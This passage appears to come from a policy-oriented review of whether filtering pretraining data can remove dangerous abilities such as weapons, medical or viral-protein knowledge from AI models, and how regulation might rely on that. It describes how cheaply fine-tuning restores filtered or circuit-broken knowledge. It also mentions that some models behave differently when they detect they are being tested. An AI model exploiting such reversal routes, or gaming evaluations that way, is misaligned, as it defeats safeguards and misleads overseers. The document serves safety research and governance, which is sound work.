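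Anthropic's trial had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, with and without the documents that a classifier had flagged. At the classifier threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because accuracy above random guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose and code showed no significant loss.

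The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. The filter may have missed relevant documents, or the model may have derived some answers from ordinary science, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The unfiltered model also had too little knowledge for the trial to show how filtering would affect a capable model.

A filter's accuracy on test documents may not predict how well it works in training. Chen and colleagues compared several classification methods on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. But a model trained on a corpus filtered by the small model and then by Claude did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter, even though adding Claude should have improved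 the filter. The researchers suggest that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

### Removing parts of documents

A mostly harmless document can still contain a few sentences of dangerous knowledge, just as the English pages in GPT-2's training data contained some French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they trained were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove the models' knowledge of medicine but keep their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

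The corpus consisted of educational web documents, only about 23 per cent of which contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in the documents it kept.

The researchers filtered tokens in two ways. Both avoided training the model to predict medical tokens, but the first left those tokens in the model's input, while the second replaced each one with a placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size.

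To measure the effect, they asked how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with the stricter token filter and about 30-fold with the document filter. The difference in loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56 per cent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one about 19 per cent higher.

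The figure of 7,000 is also somewhat uncertain, because Rathi and Radford must have extended their curve beyond the models they trained to get it. Their largest model used roughly 900 times as much computation as their smallest, so an unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would be smaller than any in the main experiment.

Other tests also suggest that the models had lost much of their medical knowledge. On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not noticeably lower them in less related subjects.

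When the researchers added even a few errors to a good classifier's labels, the filter became much less effective. Removing more tokens could compensate for a poor classifier, but it also made the models worse at other subjects. Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective by the slowdown measure, so a small amount of early exposure can matter a lot.

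### Removing families of viruses

The data to remove is easier to define for biological models, because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones, much as other language models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

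The filters removed progressively wider sets of proteins, from those of human-infecting viruses (0.11 per cent of the database entries) to those of all viruses and their close relatives (4.8 per cent). Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size or filter.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The researchers also compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally with size.

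The narrowest filter had most of the effect of the widest one. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the models got worse mostly on those families. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about three quarters of the added loss in the largest model.

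The models' skill with a viral family came largely from that family's own sequences. This is unusually specific evidence about the source of an ability, and it fits direct learning better than diffuse learning. However, the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected some of the differences.

### How easily a lost ability returns

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, so researchers also ask how much training would undo a filter. The answer can help show whether an ability was missing or hidden. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. After circuit breaking, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly brought back the suppressed knowledge, so the model must still have contained it. Filtered models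 did not gain the knowledge from the same articles, which is consistent with their never having learned it.

Fine-tuning on relevant text is a harder test. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computation for such an attempt would cost less than $100. The right text may be much harder to get than the computation, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which deal only with harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000.

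Most of the relevant text for protein models is public. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computation cost only about $80 even for the largest model. Fine-tuning on non-viral material that the filter had allowed also restored some of the ability to predict mutations, so that ability did not depend entirely on viral sequences.

Black, Hanke and colleagues note in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that filtering is the usual safeguard for models of genetic sequences, but that nobody knew how well it would withstand fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored the filtered knowledge in some cases. It also suggests that filtered models may already contain relevant information, which simple methods can extract from their internal activity.

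Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered knowledge harder to recover by also training models against some of the removed text. They filtered medical documents from the corpus, as Rathi and Radford had done, and trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to the most strongly medical documents.

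The researchers then fine-tuned the models until they predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. At 113 million parameters, this took about three times as much text with the new method as with filtering alone. At 1 billion, it took about 20 times as much, or 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million. Still, 2.09 million tokens was only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining text. The new method also made the models somewhat worse at biology and general knowledge than filtering alone did.

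The figure for filtering alone shows a problem with measuring ability by text loss. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, far too little to cover a medical education. The filtered model must either have already known much of what it needed or have caught up largely by learning the style and vocabulary of medical articles. The gap between methods lasted longer on medical questions than on the articles.

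DETER is a promising safeguard but a poor test of where an ability comes from, because a model that does badly after training against medical documents may have lost something it learned from other text. Only comparing the unfiltered model with the one that had filtering alone shows what depended on the removed documents.

### Knowledge and capability

These trials mostly measured factual knowledge of a subject, but a capability also includes being able to use those facts. To fix a failed laboratory procedure, for instance, someone must know the chemistry, form hypotheses, test them one at a time and keep track of the results. A model could learn these habits of troubleshooting from software manuals, detective stories or discussions of broken boilers, which a filter for chemistry would not remove.

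Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge, but they note that the ideal filter would remove the tokens that build the unwanted capability. A highly influential token could pass through the filter because its connection to the capability is not obvious. Glarou and Jaggi similarly call data selection a proxy for what the model will learn from the remaining text.

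Earlier evidence gives this worry some support. Computer code influenced how models solved linear equations, and XML helped induction heads form, though neither obviously teaches the skill involved. A classifier that searched for text about algebra or learning from examples would probably have left most of that code and XML in the training data. Models can also infer a fact from scattered hints, as they did with the hidden cities.

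An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* more directly separates knowing facts from being able to find them in a text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then put each question to their own models with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. They lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and find the answer in it. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore perform some of the tasks that the filter was meant to prevent. Circuit breaking impaired the use of such passages, so it could complement filtering.

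Filtering also seems to work less well on propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour after safety training. They propose that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, while propensities don't require precise knowledge. This would explain why filtering can remove knowledge of a subject but fail to remove bad behaviour, but nobody has tested the explanation by filtering for both in the same models.

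Rathi and Radford suggest using influence estimates to choose which training data to remove, as do Chen and colleagues. In principle, this could find text that builds a capability without mentioning the subject. But it would require a model that already has the capability, or at least shows signs of it, and accurate estimates for a very large corpus.

The trials therefore provide strong evidence that factual knowledge can depend on an identifiable class of text. They provide much less evidence about planning, experimentation or other general skills, because no one has built a filter for the text from which models learn them.

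### Does filtering matter more or less in larger models?

When Briakou and colleagues removed translations from the corpus, their smaller model lost more than half of its score on four major languages, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering had more effect as models grew. The three experiments differed in several ways:

| | Translation | Medicine | Viral proteins |
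|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers removed | Detected translations | Medical tokens or documents | Proteins from some or all viruses |
| Closest text that remained | Other bilingual and foreign-language text | Biology and incidental medical text | Non-viral proteins |
| Model sizes | 1 and 8 billion | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 8 million to 3 billion |
| Training text for larger models | Same amount | More, in proportion to size | Same amount |
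| Measure of the effect | Translation score | Computation an unfiltered model needs to match | Gap from an unfiltered model of the same size |
| Reported effect in larger models | Smaller | Larger | Larger |

Growth in the amount of training text doesn't explain the disagreement. The amount stayed the same in both the translation and protein experiments, yet they had opposite results. In the medical experiment, the largest model was trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest. If the filter missed the same share each time, the largest model was also trained on about 30 times as much medical text that the filter missed. That should have made filtering less effective in larger models, but it became more effective.

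Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured the loss of ability. Averaged over all 44 languages and without examples in the prompt, removing translations lowered the smaller model's score from 2.1 to 0.8 BLEU and the larger model's from 7.2 to 5.9. Both lost 1.3 points, but this was 62 per cent of the smaller model's original score and 18 per cent of the larger model's. Model size therefore appears to make a large difference if the loss is measured as a percentage, and none if it is measured in points.

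For any emergent capability, measuring the loss in points also makes filtering likely to appear more important in larger models. A small model that can barely translate has few points to lose. The smallest protein models showed almost no loss in predicting the effects of viral mutations because they could hardly predict them even without filtering.

Measuring slowdown avoids some of this problem, and we can estimate it roughly for translation. For the four major languages, the unfiltered model's score rose by 11.5 points as the number of parameters, and therefore the computation, grew eightfold. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, removing translations had the same effect as using 3.8 times less computation for the smaller model, but only 1.4 times less for the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the effect is still smaller for the larger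 model under this measure.

The data left in the corpus after filtering most plausibly explains the rest. In the translation experiment, foreign-language text still made up about 14 per cent of the training examples, and a larger model may be better at learning how two languages correspond without seeing translated sentences. By contrast, non-viral proteins contain little information about what is distinctive to a viral family, so a larger model has less to learn from once the family's own sequences are removed.

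The translation experiment offers some support for this. When the researchers also removed all the bilingual and foreign-language text they could detect, the average score across the 44 languages fell by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. Removing translations alone had lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, so the wider removal harmed the larger model more. In the protein experiment, the additional harm from a wider filter also grew with model size. However, the larger translation model lost a smaller share of its original score even after the wider removal (58 per cent, compared with 90), perhaps because it learned more from foreign text that the detector had missed.

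In both the medical and protein experiments, filtered models improved at the removed subject as they grew. The effect of filtering was larger in larger models because unfiltered models improved faster. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of dangerous ability needs to know how capable the filtered model is, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even as the filtered model approaches that level.

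Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in sufficiently large models, which might learn a capability from the few relevant passages that a filter misses or from examples in the prompt. Their largest model used about a fiftieth of the computation at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used far more, but they were all the same size, so the study could not test whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

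## What the evidence means for rules about training data

A rule about training data can restrict a document because of what it contains or because of what a model would learn from it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate problems. A pirated novel or a stolen medical record is unlawful in itself, so a regulator who finds one in a corpus doesn't need to know how it affected the model. A virology paper is legal and useful, and the only reason to exclude it is that it might help give a model a dangerous ability. A rule that excludes it for that reason needs evidence that connects the text to the ability.

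As of December 2026, the main binding rules on training data protect people's rights over documents. Efforts to prevent dangerous abilities by controlling data are mostly voluntary commitments and proposals.

| Instrument | What it assumes about tracing | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public summaries of training data | A list of sources tells readers something useful | Good for finding out whose work a developer used, too coarse to explain an ability |
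| Commitments to filter | A recognisable class of text supplies the ability | Good for specialised facts, largely untested for general skills |
| Restricted access to biological data | A narrow set of data supplies the ability, and developers cannot get it elsewhere | Good for viral proteins, but only if the data is not already public |
| Orders to delete data or unlearn it | Removing certain documents removes what the model learned from them | Good if few documents carry the information, poor for skills with many sources |
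| Audits that predict abilities from a dataset | The corpus determines what a model will be able to do | Poor, because model size, training method and chance also matter |
| Capability tests and access controls | None | Do not depend on tracing, but have other weaknesses |

### Public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their private data in general terms. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content (small companies can list fewer). They give the total amount of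 text only as one of three broad ranges, and don't have to reveal how much came from each source.

Those proportions can decide whether a model learns from a set of documents at all, as in the experiment with invented biographies. Two developers could publish the same summary even if only one of them had used enough of the relevant text. The summary would also miss small amounts of important text, just as a list of domains would not have revealed the French in GPT-2's corpus.

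The Commission left out such details to protect trade secrets, and because its main aim was to help authors, people whose personal data is in the corpus, and others exercise their legal rights. It also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to evaluate models' risks, but they would need far more information to trace an ability. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rule, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer trained on a particular work.

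Compliance started slowly. The rule has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other models against up to 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored 97 per cent for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft may not have intended as a summary, scored 25 per cent. Its answer to the template's question about whether the developer used public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. The usefulness score measures how well a summary helps people act on their rights, so even a perfect score would not mean that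 anyone could trace an ability to specific training examples.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The same month, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral were hard to find. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* website has since counted 80 summaries.

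California also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and gave no details of specific datasets.

### Commitments to filter

Filtering training data directly targets a model's abilities, but developers mostly decide for themselves whether to do it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy institute GovAI, covers five current safeguards against the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks: filtering the pretraining data, training the model further, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release.

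The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. It does not specify which text to remove or how much of it a filter must catch.

Filtering is also hard to fit into developers' own safety frameworks because of its timing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies. Most set thresholds for dangerous abilities and use tests to determine whether a model has crossed one. But a developer has to filter the training data before there is a model to test. If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can only filter the data for the next model or pretrain this one again on filtered data. To filter in time, the developer has to anticipate the ability, for example from tests of an earlier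 model.

A promise to filter also means little unless it includes a measure of success, because a filter can remove most of the dangerous documents and still leave enough for the model to learn the skill. Outsiders can't easily check how well a filter worked, because they would need the corpus or a pair of models trained with and without it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises findings of the International AI Safety Report, describes implementation of the companies' frameworks as mixed and hard to verify from outside. A more useful commitment would specify a result that others could test, such as a maximum score on questions about weapons, even after fine-tuning on a given amount of relevant text.

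Requiring developers to publish what they removed would create a different danger, because it could help people find harmful material. Reuel and colleagues discuss LAION-5B, a public dataset that lists the web addresses of images. If its maintainers simply deleted the addresses of harmful images, anyone could find those addresses by comparing the old and new versions. A public list of the papers that a developer had removed as too dangerous would have the same effect.

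### Restricted access to biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal published in *Science*, calls on governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of data about pathogens and leave almost all other data open. The system would have five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The strictest controls would apply to the data that contributes most to dangerous abilities in models, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Axios contrasts it with the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research by training AI on massive scientific datasets.

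The experiments with protein models suggest that a narrow set of data can matter a great deal, since the narrowest filter had most of the effect of the widest. However, the removed sequences are public, and inexpensive fine-tuning on them reversed most of the effect. Restrictions should therefore work better for unpublished data, such as new measurements of how mutations affect a virus's spread.

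The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that restricting large amounts of biological data is impractical and more likely to hinder research, because models' capabilities depend on the data. This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow, but the same dependence makes restrictions effective. A new epidemic is a harder case, because vaccine developers may urgently need the restricted data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this issue for the early COVID-19 outbreak.

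### Orders to delete data or unlearn it

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. If a company collected data unlawfully, regulators may seek deletion of the whole model trained on it, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Machine unlearning could be a less drastic solution. Its methods aim to remove the effect of chosen data without training a new model from scratch.

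*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says that experts still dispute how the right to erasure applies to trained models. It also argues that people use "unlearning" for two different aims. Removal means ensuring that certain documents have no effect on the model's parameters, which usually requires retraining without them. Suppression means making unwanted output less likely, by training the model further or by filtering its output. Most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress, so the information may still be in the parameters. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. A model retrained without someone's phone number might still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

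Whether a deletion order works therefore depends on its purpose. In the earlier example, a model could learn a skill from any 200 of 1,000 documents. Suppose 300 of them belong to one publisher, and a court orders the developer to delete those and retrain the model. The retrained model does not use the publisher's work, so the order remedies the unauthorized use. But the model still learns the skill from the other 700 documents, so the order fails if it was meant to remove the skill.

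Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. It can still produce images that resemble Mickey Mouse. This is weak evidence that models can infer what developers have removed, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character, which a more thorough filter might have removed. The models that identified hidden cities are better evidence, since none of the fine-tuning examples named those cities.

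Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a model copied a particular work. An artist could train a model without the work and show that it produces something different. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, two models trained on the same data can also produce different images. The developer could retrain the model and get much the same image, but other copies or imitations of the work may have remained in the data. Either side would need a thorough search of the corpus and many training runs to make a convincing case.

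Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will improve significantly soon. They recommend that policymakers define what counts as a reasonable effort to remove data and suppress related output, rather than expect perfect results.

### Audits that predict abilities

If auditors could predict a model's abilities from its training data, regulators could act before anyone trained the model. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers who train on data that causes harmful behaviour could face a higher burden of proof before releasing a model. They also list many unsolved problems, including how to search huge corpora, inspect them without exposing private information, attribute a model's behaviour to its data, and verify that the developer trained on the corpus it showed auditors.

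Some of these tools have improved since 2024. Reuel and colleagues described a search tool limited to a corpus of 1.6 terabytes, whereas OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens, and TrackStar can estimate influence across a whole pretraining corpus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that tracing risky abilities to particular examples could help developers build safer corpora, but warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

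Better tools alone would not make a model's abilities predictable, because the pretraining data is only one of their causes. Models trained on the same documents can differ in ability because of their size or random seed, and some further training after pretraining can make an ability appear in a much smaller model.

To predict a model's capabilities from its training data, an auditor would also need to know the model's size, the training settings and the plans for fine-tuning, and could at best give a probability. Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder because the model learns from its own attempts, which don't exist when the auditor inspects the data.

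A more modest audit is possible for specialised facts. If a corpus contains almost nothing about a family of viruses, a model trained on it will probably know little about them. If it contains many papers on those viruses, the regulator has a reason to test the finished model more thoroughly. For general skills such as planning, nobody yet knows which documents an auditor should look for.

### The case for governing through data

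Filtering acts before a dangerous ability exists, so it does not depend on anyone detecting misuse later. This matters most for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor their conversations, refuse suspicious requests or withdraw the model. Bogen and colleagues note that open-weight models cannot enforce filters on their own output, so these filters have to be part of the system that runs the model. By contrast, a gap in a model's knowledge is present in every copy. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also withstood far more fine-tuning than models with other safeguards, and filtering required little extra computation during training.

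Users can sometimes trick a model into revealing facts it has learned to withhold, but not facts it never learned. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and others could misuse alignment methods, claims more broadly that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless someone supplies it through later training or in the prompt. That is plausible for an obscure laboratory measurement but too strong as a general rule, since models trained on the artificial language with lawyers and telephones inferred combinations that never appeared in their training text.

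### The case against

Many dangerous tasks rely on ordinary knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from what a high-school chemistry course teaches. A developer who removed all such chemistry from the corpus would make the model useless to students and many scientists. The filtering trials mostly removed specialised material, which avoided this conflict, but they did not settle whether a filter could remove skills such as troubleshooting.

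Users can also supply the missing knowledge. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and only needs a model to explain the difficult steps. Another person might need only one more detail about a chemical reaction, and that detail is harmless on its own. In both cases, the danger depends on what the user already knows, which the developer can't control by changing the training data. Filtering may therefore offer less protection as models get better at finding and working with documents.

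Censors could use the same methods. *Position* notes that changing pretraining data requires enormous computing resources, expertise and access to the whole training process, so only well-resourced organisations could misuse it. But a government could require developers to remove a political subject from their corpora. This could be harder to notice than other forms of censorship, because the model may seem ignorant of the subject, whereas a refusal to discuss it would reveal the restriction.

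### Testing models and controlling access

Testers can check whether a model has a dangerous ability without knowing which training documents produced it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports. Its evaluation unit has a staff of only 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

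Tests can also miss an ability if the scoring is too strict, if the model gets too few attempts, or if the ability only appears when someone fine-tunes the model after release. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name, warns that this makes tests before release less reliable. Filtering the training data has an advantage here because a model can't use knowledge it never acquired, however it behaves during a test. Developers still need tests to find out whether the filter missed anything.

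Access controls leave the ability in place and limit who can use it. Examples from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include verifying users' identities, offering different levels of access, and releasing a model in stages. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for biology, in which access depends on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. A vaccine researcher could then use a model trained on data about dangerous viruses, whereas filtering would remove that data for every user.

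These controls work only while the developer keeps the parameters private. According to BISI, 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the leading tools is therefore both risky and freely available. Only 3 per cent of the 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards. Adding a filter or an access control to an open tool now will affect new versions but not the copies people have already downloaded.
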